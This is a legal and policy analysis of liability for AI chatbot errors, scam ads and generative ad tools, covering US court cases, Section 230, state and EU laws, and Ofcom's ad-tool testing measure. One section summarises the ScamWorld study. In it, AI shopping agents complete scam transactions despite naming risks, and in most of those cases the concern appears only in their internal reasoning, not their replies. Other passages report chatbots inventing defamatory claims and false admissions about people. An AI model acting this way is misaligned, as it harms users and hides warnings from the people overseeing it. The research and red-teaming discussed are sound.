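Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

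Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success against Google, though his case is at an earlier stage. His complaint lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record he doesn't have. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. Delaware courts let a claim proceed at this stage if success is merely possible.

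Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the AI made any of the 22 statements. Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached employees who could have corrected them. Reporting false statements to a developer can therefore help prove that it knew about them, much as reporting a scam ad can for the platform that hosts it.

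Other parts of the complaint look weaker. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having an "engineered bias" against him. Chatbots readily produce false admissions of this kind, and nothing suggests that this one had access to Google's records. Adams let the allegations stand only because she could not rule them out before the parties exchanged evidence. She also put off considering Google's disclaimers because she did not know which users had seen them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier brought and dropped a similar case against Meta.

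Disclaimers will probably protect the company behind a general-purpose chatbot better than they protect an airline. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT answers questions about everything and warns people to check. An airline that offers a chatbot specifically to explain its refund rules invites passengers to rely on what it says, and a small-print warning that the answers may be wrong is hard to reconcile with that invitation.

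In the most important product-liability case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. She argued that the app was a defectively designed product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that classing the output as a product rather than speech was a way round the usual legal defences. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including claims against Google, which had ties to the company and its technology. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so no higher court has reviewed that ruling.

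Newer suits involve other kinds of harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Women whose likenesses appear in sexual deepfakes are suing the maker of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause their case or move it to Texas.

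These cases offer little guidance on a business that rents its model from a developer. If an airline's chatbot gives a passenger false information, the passenger would naturally bring a claim against the airline, but the flaw may be in a model the airline can't inspect. Moffatt suggests that the airline has to compensate the passenger. Whether it can then recover the money from the developer depends largely on their contract.

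### Whether Section 230 covers text a model writes

A company whose chatbot makes a false statement seems poorly placed to claim immunity under the "material contribution" test that American courts apply to ads, because writing the statement is a direct contribution to it.

Many people who know the law well accept the argument that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. *Does Section 230 Protect AI* (Brown) reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer take the same view in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI output might fall outside Section 230. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance his industry from the protection before the Senate that year, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner.

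Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for protection. According to GZERO Media, she argued that users should bear responsibility because output depends entirely on what they ask for, but conceded that this would be hard to prove in court. She told Reason that liability was hard to justify when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got round them. Her argument that users are responsible has some force when a user sets out to get a defamatory story about a neighbour, but almost none when a passenger asks an honest question about refunds, because the passenger contributed nothing false.

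A chatbot that quotes a customer's review word for word is close to an ordinary host. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that a summary of many reviews may count as new content, and advises companies to separate features that host content from those that generate it. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) argues that neither the user nor the chatbot is the sole author of generated text. Even if that is right, it doesn't help the company much, because being partly responsible for the text is enough to lose Section 230 protection.

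The airline could claim Section 230 immunity by arguing that the false refund rule came from OpenAI's model, and that OpenAI is "another" content provider. Developers can't make this argument, so if it succeeded, deployers would have an immunity that developers lack. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) asks whether output is the speech of the developer or of the platform deploying it, and the question is unsettled. The argument will probably fail for a typical customer-service chatbot, because the airline decides what the chatbot is for, writes its instructions, supplies its documents and presents its answers as the airline's own. That makes the airline at least partly responsible for the answers. A passenger could also sue over a broken promise, a type of claim that Section 230 doesn't block.

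By late 2026 the courts had not settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated output, partly because defendants had avoided raising it. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against Walters, nor did Google in its motion against Starbuck, which assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad precedent in a case it could win on ordinary defamation law. One of Starbuck's lawyers wrote in the Daily Journal in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended the protection to defamation by chatbot, and Crowell & Moring still described generated output as an open question in August. The closest rulings concern Meta's ad tools.

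Other developments make the Section 230 defence less useful, even to a company that might eventually win on it. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises a Ninth Circuit decision that a company denied immunity cannot appeal immediately. The company must keep defending the case, which can cost so much that a small company has to settle.

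Companies can also argue that if the words are their own, the First Amendment protects them as speech. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to accept, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. In a follow-up article, Crowell & Moring suggest that features which generate new content could lose both defences. Even if the output is speech, the First Amendment has never protected fraud, and it gives misleading commercial statements little protection.

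### State laws on responsibility for AI

California has ruled out the argument that Air Canada seemed to make. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers deployers as well as developers. It creates no new claim, and a deployer can still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that the claimant or another company was also to blame.

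Utah has a similar consumer protection rule, under which a business can't excuse a violation by saying generative AI made the statement. Federal courts seem to be moving toward the same approach without a special statute. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit indicated that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, the federal hacking law treats a person as the one who accessed it, though Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person.

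California also regulates companion chatbots, the kind that simulate friendship or romance. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service.

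Colorado's experience shows how hard it has been to pass a broader law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the act's repeal on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments.

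Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide if commercially reasonable.

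Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Victims get no new right to sue. In discrimination cases under existing law, however, courts must hold the developer and the deployer each responsible for its share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Few other statutes settle who pays when a company uses another company's model and it fails.

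This law covers neither the airline's chatbot nor scam ads. It excludes advertising and content moderation. It also excludes systems that answer consumers' questions if nobody intends or markets them for the listed decisions and a usage policy forbids that use.

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law take effect the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's detailed rules, which also cover a separate state law on chatbots, were still in draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has offered only a non-binding statement that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"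 at first. The Chamber wants at least a year's delay, while consumer groups including EPIC want stronger rules.

### What is left to general law

The best-known American AI laws don't reach most deployers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 mentions theft by false pretences by an unsupervised AI, but only as part of a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that misleads customers one at a time will fall far below that threshold.

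| Law | Does it cover an airline's refund chatbot? | Who can act on a breach | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No | Regulators | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, but only to disclose that it is an AI | Regulators | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only for injury, or damage to property or private data | Victims | Starts 9 December 2026 |
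| California AB 316 | Yes, by removing one defence | Claimants with a claim under other law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, in most cases | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | State authorities | In force; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Negligence and consumer law | Yes | Victims, regulators or both | In force |

Under the EU's general consumer law, a trader who gives a consumer false information that could affect a purchase commits a misleading practice. In 2015 the Court of Justice applied this rule to a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for a bill, so that he paid two providers for the same days. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer was enough, whether or not the company meant to mislead him. An airline whose chatbot misstates the refund rules seems to be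 in the same position. Member states must also give consumers harmed by misleading practices a remedy, such as compensation or a price reduction.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices without proving intent, and many state laws also let consumers sue. Attorneys general have started to use these powers against AI companies. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. The defendant is again a developer, and the case is too new to show whether the theory will succeed in court.

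General law normally provides a remedy only after someone has been misled, and it relies on people bringing claims. Few would spend months pursuing C$650.88, as Moffatt did. Someone who loses their savings because a chatbot said a fake investment fund was genuine has more reason to sue, but must show that the deployer was careless and that the answer caused the loss. A deployer that fears such a case has a reason to test its chatbot, but no rule sets how much testing is enough, and no regulator checks the testing.

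Claimants may also struggle to prove what a chatbot told them. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot. The AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only high-risk systems, so a passenger who doesn't save the conversation may have to rely on whatever records the airline chose to keep.

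## When the ad seller is also the AI deployer

Meta gives advertisers generative AI tools that write and illustrate ads, so a scam ad on Facebook may contain text that Meta's own software wrote. The rules for ad sellers and the rules for AI deployers could then both apply to the same ad.

### Ten versions of a dubious ad

Horwitz ran into one of these tools during his November 2025 test. His ad, which lawyers had cleared, showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer. To be safe, he had limited its text to the question about 10% weekly returns.

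Before he published the ad, an AI feature called Advantage+ produced ten variants with new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. Some also had new text. One asked readers whether they were tired of living paycheck to paycheck and offered "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

Horwitz had no system and had promised nobody an income. The tool had turned his question into a false statement of fact. This matters legally because offences such as fraud by false representation depend on the claims in the ad.

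Meta suggested that he authorise all ten versions. Its system would then test them and spend his money on the ones that performed best. For a scam, the best performer is probably the version that fools the most people. He declined, partly because some of the new claims broke Reuters' rule against making false statements.

None of the ten variants ran, so the experiment can't show whether Meta's review would have stopped them. It was also a single trial. Meta said in December 2024 that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month, but nobody has published how many of those were scams. There is some evidence of the problem in practice, since one platform told Ofcom that it had restricted some campaigns made partly with its own tool because of concerns related to fraud.

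### Ofcom's testing measure

Ofcom's draft codes would require the largest social networks and search engines to look for such weaknesses themselves. The measure is called F1, or FAU F1 in the version for social networks.

F1 covers any of these platforms that gives advertisers a tool for creating ads, if the tool generates new content or substantially changes existing content in response to a prompt. Tools that write ad copy, draw backgrounds, produce voiceovers or translate ads would count. The platform is covered even if another company built the tool or advertisers use it on a separate site that the platform controls. Tools that only adjust colours or schedule campaigns do not count.

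General-purpose AI tools are also exempt. Advertisers told Ofcom that they use ChatGPT, Canva and Google's image generator Nano Banana, as well as the platforms' own ad tools. A fraudster could make a picture with Nano Banana and run it as an ad on Google. Google would have to screen the ad, but F1 would not require it to have tested Nano Banana for that use. The exemption is understandable because the Act's duty concerns paid ads, not AI in general, but it leaves fraudsters an easy alternative to the platforms' ad tools.

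A platform would have to test its tool before launch, again as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards, and then at regular intervals for as long as advertisers use it. The platform would choose the interval and the method, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make the tool produce scam ads. It would also have to collect data, such as the share of test ads that were fraudulent or the tricks that got round the safeguards.

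It must then take appropriate steps to fix or reduce the weaknesses it finds, such as filtering prompts and outputs. It must keep a log of the tests and decisions for at least three years and make it available to the tool's developers and those who oversee its risks.

The draft sets no limit on how many scam ads a tool may produce in testing, and the platform doesn't have to publish the log. Testing is also limited because the tool can't verify whether an advertiser is telling the truth. A filter could easily catch a promised return of 10% a week, or a banker's face in an ad for a chat group. But a filter can't determine whether the phrase "proven system" is false, because an honest firm may well have one. The platform has to check the advertiser to find out.

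Ofcom's evidence for F1 is mostly indirect. It cites a review of 56 studies, with more than 86,000 participants, in which people correctly identified deepfakes only about 55% of the time. It also cites Microsoft's finding that repeatedly attacking one model and fixing its weaknesses cut its harmful output by an average of 75%. Neither finding concerns ad tools. Another study showed that a model could write a scam email after researchers removed its safeguards, which is weak evidence about a tool whose safeguards a platform controls.

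Some platforms told Ofcom that their ad tools were not a risk factor for fraud. Ofcom provisionally disagrees and expects more evidence to appear once platforms start testing. That reasoning is slightly circular, but the circularity would be a poor reason to reject such a cheap measure.

Ofcom estimates that a platform starting from nothing would spend £27,100 to £160,000 to set up testing for one text-and-image tool and run the first test, using about 500 hostile prompts. Each repeat would cost £3,400 to £26,100, and upkeep £6,800 to £40,000 a year. These figures leave out computing costs and repairs. At the top of these ranges, a platform that repeated the test four times in the first year would spend about £304,000, which Meta earned from ads in little more than a minute in 2025.

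### The investors' suit

In the United States, investors in *Bouck v. Meta* have argued that these tools make Meta a co-author of scam ads. They say they lost more than $300 million on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. One ad, from an account called "AI Investment", used the image of Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, to promote a group that promised daily returns of 30% to 40%. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy the shares. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025, then collapsed to 15 cents when it became known how many shares the fraudsters held.

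In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. As in Forrest's case, the investors only had to allege a "material contribution" by Meta. They pointed to three tools. One chooses the format and layout, another mixes pictures and text the advertiser supplies, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, generates new text and images.

*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes how the judge used Horwitz's experiment to show that the third tool could write fraudulent claims the advertiser had never made.

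The same day, Seeborg rejected the suit by the impersonated advisers, Suddeth and Perkins, because they alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, not that its tools wrote them. At a later hearing on their amended complaint, he called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think Seeborg was wrong about the tools. They argue that a generative tool is neutral because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. That is a good argument when the tool only changes how an advertiser's own lie is presented, but a much weaker one when the tool adds a new false claim, as it did for Horwitz.

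In the March ruling, Seeborg also said that a jury could find that Meta learned of the fraud when it reviewed the ads, because they were so obviously absurd, and that Meta could not plead ignorance on the grounds that software did the reviewing. Tushnet objects that this punishes Meta for having automated review instead of none. She also points out that if the ads were so absurd, the investors may struggle to show that believing them was reasonable. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge skipped the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. Their criticisms seem fair. The judge's other theory, that Meta may have known as soon as a scammer asked the tool for such an ad, also depends on when a machine "knows" something.

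Seeborg dismissed the suit on 11 June in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The dismissal rested on SLUSA, a 1998 federal law that bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling certain securities, broadly those traded on national exchanges. The investors had argued that the ads never mentioned the shares and only drew them into the WhatsApp groups. Seeborg answered that if Meta's false statements mattered to the decision to buy, SLUSA barred the claims, and if they didn't matter, Meta hadn't caused the loss.

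The investors therefore lost because of the same argument that got them past Section 230. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason, and investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

Seeborg left the investors free to sue under federal securities law, but that would be hard. The main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, lets private investors sue the "maker" of a false statement, which the Supreme Court has defined as whoever has ultimate authority over it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* suggests that a platform whose tools assemble the ad might qualify. Meta could reasonably respond that the advertiser authorises the new text Advantage+ writes, and that the mixing tools use the advertiser's own material even though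 they decide what each viewer sees.

No court has decided whether Meta's tools wrote any of the ads that deceived these investors, because Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true. No appeals court has reviewed his view of Section 230 either. SLUSA probably would not bar the co-author argument for victims who sue individually, or who put money into a fake fund rather than listed shares.

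### The Santa Clara complaint

Santa Clara County is making the co-author argument in a suit that SLUSA's bar on class actions should not stop. The county filed it in May 2026 on behalf of the people of California, under the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws. Much of the County Counsel's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* concerns what Meta told the public about fighting scams. But the county also alleges that Meta "actively contributes to the creation and development of scam ads", wording that closely follows Section 230's definition of a content provider.

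The county relies on Meta's terms for its generative tools. According to the county, Meta warns in those terms that the output may be inaccurate or misleading and disclaims liability for it, yet asserts ownership rights over it. The ownership clause is weak evidence, since Meta can own an ad without having come up with the lie in it. The warning is more useful to the county because it shows that Meta foresaw misleading ads. Meta can point to its help page, which describes the tool as adjusting an ad while keeping its core message, and argue that the scammer supplies the core message of a scam ad.

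The county's main example of a tool making an ad worse is Horwitz's experiment, in which he rejected the variants. To win on this point, the county will probably need examples of scam ads that ran with text Meta's software had written, and only Meta is likely to have those records. The theory would also cover only ads in which the tool added something false. If a fraudster wrote the whole ad himself, the county would be left with its claims about Meta's own statements. No ruling on the complaint had emerged by early December 2026.

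### Ads inside chatbots

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people use each week. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and places the ad. *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the number of advertisers rose from 60,000 to 100,000 in the two weeks to late October. OpenAI therefore had nearly 3,000 new advertisers to check each day.

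OpenAI now accepts some health and finance ads, both common subjects for scams. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's ad rules between March and August.

*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the promises the company made in its October statement. OpenAI says it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's output and does not let them influence the answers. It also says it assesses whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable people. Advertisers can list phrases they don't want their ads to appear near.

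Outside firms are also starting to check the placements. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of them, IAS, is doing so for a handpicked group of advertisers, with no date for wider access.

Keeping ads out of sensitive conversations could protect some people from scams. But most of these checks protect advertisers from appearing in embarrassing conversations and don't show whether the advertiser is genuine, which a user needs to know before sending money.

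Ad rules written for social networks and search engines fit chatbots awkwardly. In Britain, an ad in ChatGPT seems to count as a paid ad, but the scam-ad duties bind only the largest social networks and search engines. Ofcom has said that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service, so ChatGPT might qualify. Even then, the duty for search engines concerns ads that people see through search results. OpenAI's new visual ads, which it planned to test first in the United States, appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and it would be odd to call that a search result. The same advertiser could therefore face different rules depending on what the user typed.

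Taiwan's definition fits better because it doesn't depend on what kind of service shows the ad, though the government's first list of regulated companies did not include OpenAI. In the EU, the Coyote ruling would make it hard for OpenAI to claim the hosting exemption for ads that its own model selects and ranks. American courts would probably give OpenAI the same Section 230 protection as Meta for an ad the advertiser wrote, unless OpenAI's software rewrote it.

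Suppose a user sees an ad for a fake investment fund in ChatGPT, asks whether the fund is genuine, and ChatGPT says yes. That answer is OpenAI's own output, not the advertiser's. Nobody paid for it, so paid-ad duties don't cover it, and the user would have to rely on general law. If advertising had influenced the answer, the user could also argue that OpenAI had broken its promise that ads don't influence answers.

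### Agents that meet scam sites

Scam ads can also deceive AI agents, which browse websites and act on a user's behalf. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sponsored Google listing that led to a fake Aldi store selling a television on wheels. Google's AI summary correctly stated that Aldi did not sell one. A shopping agent that followed the ad would have reached the fake store just as a person would.

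To see what agents do on scam sites, Wu and colleagues collected more than 88,000 web addresses that victims and authorities had reported as scams. Most of the sites had disappeared or survived only in part, so the researchers rebuilt 363 of them, in 26 languages, as working copies on their own computers. They built 53 legitimate sites the same way. Each agent got an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and no money changed hands.

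Every scam site showed a warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over details. One rental site, for example, required the agent to send a $150 deposit to a private individual and stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, whatever it said about the site.

| Model | Deceived on scam sites | Identified scam sites when asked | Completed tasks on legitimate sites |
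|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 100% |

When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them as scams. In 220 of the 492 cases of deception, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that voiced a concern and went ahead anyway usually cited the user's request as their reason, as if being told to book a rental meant accepting any terms the site added. Overall, the agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

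Adding one sentence to the user's request, telling the agent to check for scams before paying or sharing details, lowered the rate at which agents were deceived by 24 percentage points across the three models tested with it. It also lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by three percentage points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

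The test has no human comparison, so it can't show whether an agent is easier to fool than the person it works for. It starts with the agent already on the site, so it doesn't measure how often agents would reach scam sites through ads or searches. The researchers had to add the warning sign on about half of the scam sites. Real scams often show nothing suspicious until after the payment, so agents could do worse on the open web. But most of the models belong to their makers' cheaper ranges, and stronger ones may do better.

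A company that runs such an agent would miss many signs of trouble if it read only the agent's messages. In 164 of the 220 cases where the agent identified a specific risk, the concern appeared only in its internal reasoning, not in its responses.

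## Which scam-ad duties would work for AI deployers

The duties on ad platforms suit some AI deployers much better than others, as two invented cases illustrate.

A British clothes shop runs a support chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the chatbot tells a customer, Maya, that she has 90. She sends back a £60 coat after two months, and the shop refuses to refund her.

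An American service sells cloned voices, also using a rented model. A customer pays $5, uploads a recording of someone who works on a bank's fraud helpline, and gets a cloned voice that will read any script. He uses it to phone the bank's customers and tell them to move their savings to a "safe account". One of them, Luis, loses $8,000.

Nobody set out to deceive Maya, but Luis lost his money to a criminal. Like a scam advertiser, the criminal was a paying customer of the business whose tools he used.

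### Identity and licence checks

Checking shoppers' identities would not help Maya, because no customer caused the mistake. The voice service, by contrast, is in much the same position as a platform with a new advertiser, because it has an account holder, usually a payment, and a chance to check the customer before it delivers anything.

*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, by the US product-testing non-profit Consumer Reports, found that four of the six services it examined had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning as of March 2025. According to Dataconomy, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got past it by playing recorded audio. Descript made the speaker read out a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without another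 cloning service. Some of the companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards.

Descript's consent statement is the closest equivalent to Ofcom's check that an account holder works for the company in the ad, since a criminal can't easily get a bank employee to read it. An identity check is more useful after a scam, when the police want to find the customer. Several of the six services asked only for a name and email address, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*. Consumer Reports wants them to collect card details so that misuse can be traced.

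Some proposals for other AI businesses are more demanding. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that cloud companies renting out large amounts of computing power could collect proof of incorporation, a registered address and lists of directors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes such checks as feasible, partly because very few customers need that much computing power. A voice service with thousands of customers paying $5 each doesn't have that advantage.

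*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents register before they make significant transactions, and that the businesses they deal with check the registration. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, much as banks must check their customers more thoroughly than coffee shops do. Similarly, a voice service could let anyone use its stock voices and ask for identity and consent only when a customer wants to clone a real person's voice. Taiwan's experience suggests the identity check alone would have a moderate effect.

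A licence check needs an official register and a customer to look up on it. If a company rents a model to offer investment advice, the developer could look the company up on the financial regulator's register, as Ofcom's draft would require platforms to do for financial advertisers. That could stop an unlicensed adviser from using the model. The check can't deal with a general-purpose chatbot that starts recommending shares during a conversation, because no firm has applied to give the advice. The deployer would have to make the chatbot refuse to give such advice, or find an authorised firm to take responsibility for its answers.

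Maya's shop needs no licence to explain its returns policy. The voice service could look up a customer who claimed to work for a bank and call him back through the bank's switchboard. But the man who cheated Luis would say he was making an audiobook, just as the Reuters reporter left the financial services box unticked. So the service would have to notice that the script asks people to move money to a "safe account". Consumer Reports recommends blocking phrases that are common in scams.

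### Testing before release

Testing suits the shop better than it suits an ad platform, because the shop can compare every answer with its own returns policy, while a platform can't easily tell whether an advertiser has a "proven system".

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, already considers a business responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which the CMA published in March, advises businesses to test an agent before deploying it, have an experienced person review its conversations regularly, and correct mistakes quickly. One of its examples is an agent that misapplies a shop's returns policy.

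Testing can't catch every mistake, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If the shop asks 500 questions about refunds and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers ask 100,000 such questions a year, up to 600 could get a wrong answer. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need to ask about 30,000 test questions without finding an error. It is usually cheaper to limit what the chatbot can say, for instance by making it copy the policy word for word or send refund requests to an employee.

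Ofcom's measure F1, on testing ad generation tools, also suits the voice service. The service could hire people to try to get past its consent check with recorded audio and other cloned voices, as Consumer Reports did. The test would have to include calls made with the finished clone, since testers can't tell from a harmless sample text what script the customer will type in later.

### Action after a complaint

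The shop can correct its chatbot's instructions in an afternoon, and the correction applies to every later conversation. Ad platforms have a harder job because the same fraudsters keep returning with new accounts. But a stay-down duty, which requires keeping removed content from reappearing, has to work differently for a chatbot. The chatbot writes each answer afresh, so the shop can't match new answers against a removed file. It would have to check draft answers and block any that promise a refund after 30 days.

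Sometimes the problem is in the model the deployer rents. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) points out that a developer can't retrain a model after every complaint, so quick fixes may need the developer and deployer to work together. If a deadline binds only the deployer, its only way to comply could be to switch the chatbot off, which is a reasonable last resort for a shop.

A notice duty would be a poor replacement for the shop's ordinary liability. If the shop owed nothing until someone reported the mistake, Maya would get no refund, just like the first victim of a scam ad. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada although nobody seems to have reported the chatbot's error beforehand. Notice should create an additional duty to fix the system without affecting the customer's claim.

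For the voice service, notice matters much more. Once the bank complains, the service can close the account, delete the clone and compare new uploads with the employee's voice. However, the fraudster may have saved recordings that he can still use, whereas people stop seeing an ad once a platform removes it. The duty protects Luis's neighbours only if the fraudster needs the service for each new call.

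The NO FAKES Act, a US bill, would go further than removal on request. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), it would create a federal right over AI-made copies of a person's voice or likeness, require platforms to monitor for them, and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work. Monitoring would spare the bank from reporting each new clone, but someone would need to review each match, because some people sound alike and the employee may want to clone her own voice.

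### Records and a responsible manager

Chatbots can't have a direct equivalent of an ad library, because publishing people's conversations would invade their privacy. A deployer could instead publish how many chatbot errors it confirmed, what they were about and how long each took to correct. Even this may not be worth the effort for a small shop, which might have only a few complaints to report in a year.

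A duty to give customers a copy of their own conversation would help Maya more. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the airline's failure to provide evidence about the correct fare as a sign that the evidence would not have helped it. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to missing transcripts by having courts accept the customer's reasonable account of what the chatbot said if the deployer kept no record. This would give deployers a reason to keep records, even without a rule on how to store them.

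The voice service should send its records mainly to banks and the police, since a public list of the scripts it blocked would also teach fraudsters what to avoid. Australia's planned duty for banks and platforms to report scams is a closer model than an ad library, because the service has the customer's details.

Either business could easily name a responsible manager, who would receive complaints and have the authority to turn the system off. In a shop with eight employees, this would be the owner anyway, so the duty adds nothing. It matters more in a chain where the marketing department bought the chatbot, the IT department runs it and customer service hears the complaints.

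### Penalties tied to revenue

A penalty based on revenue works poorly in both cases, though for opposite reasons.

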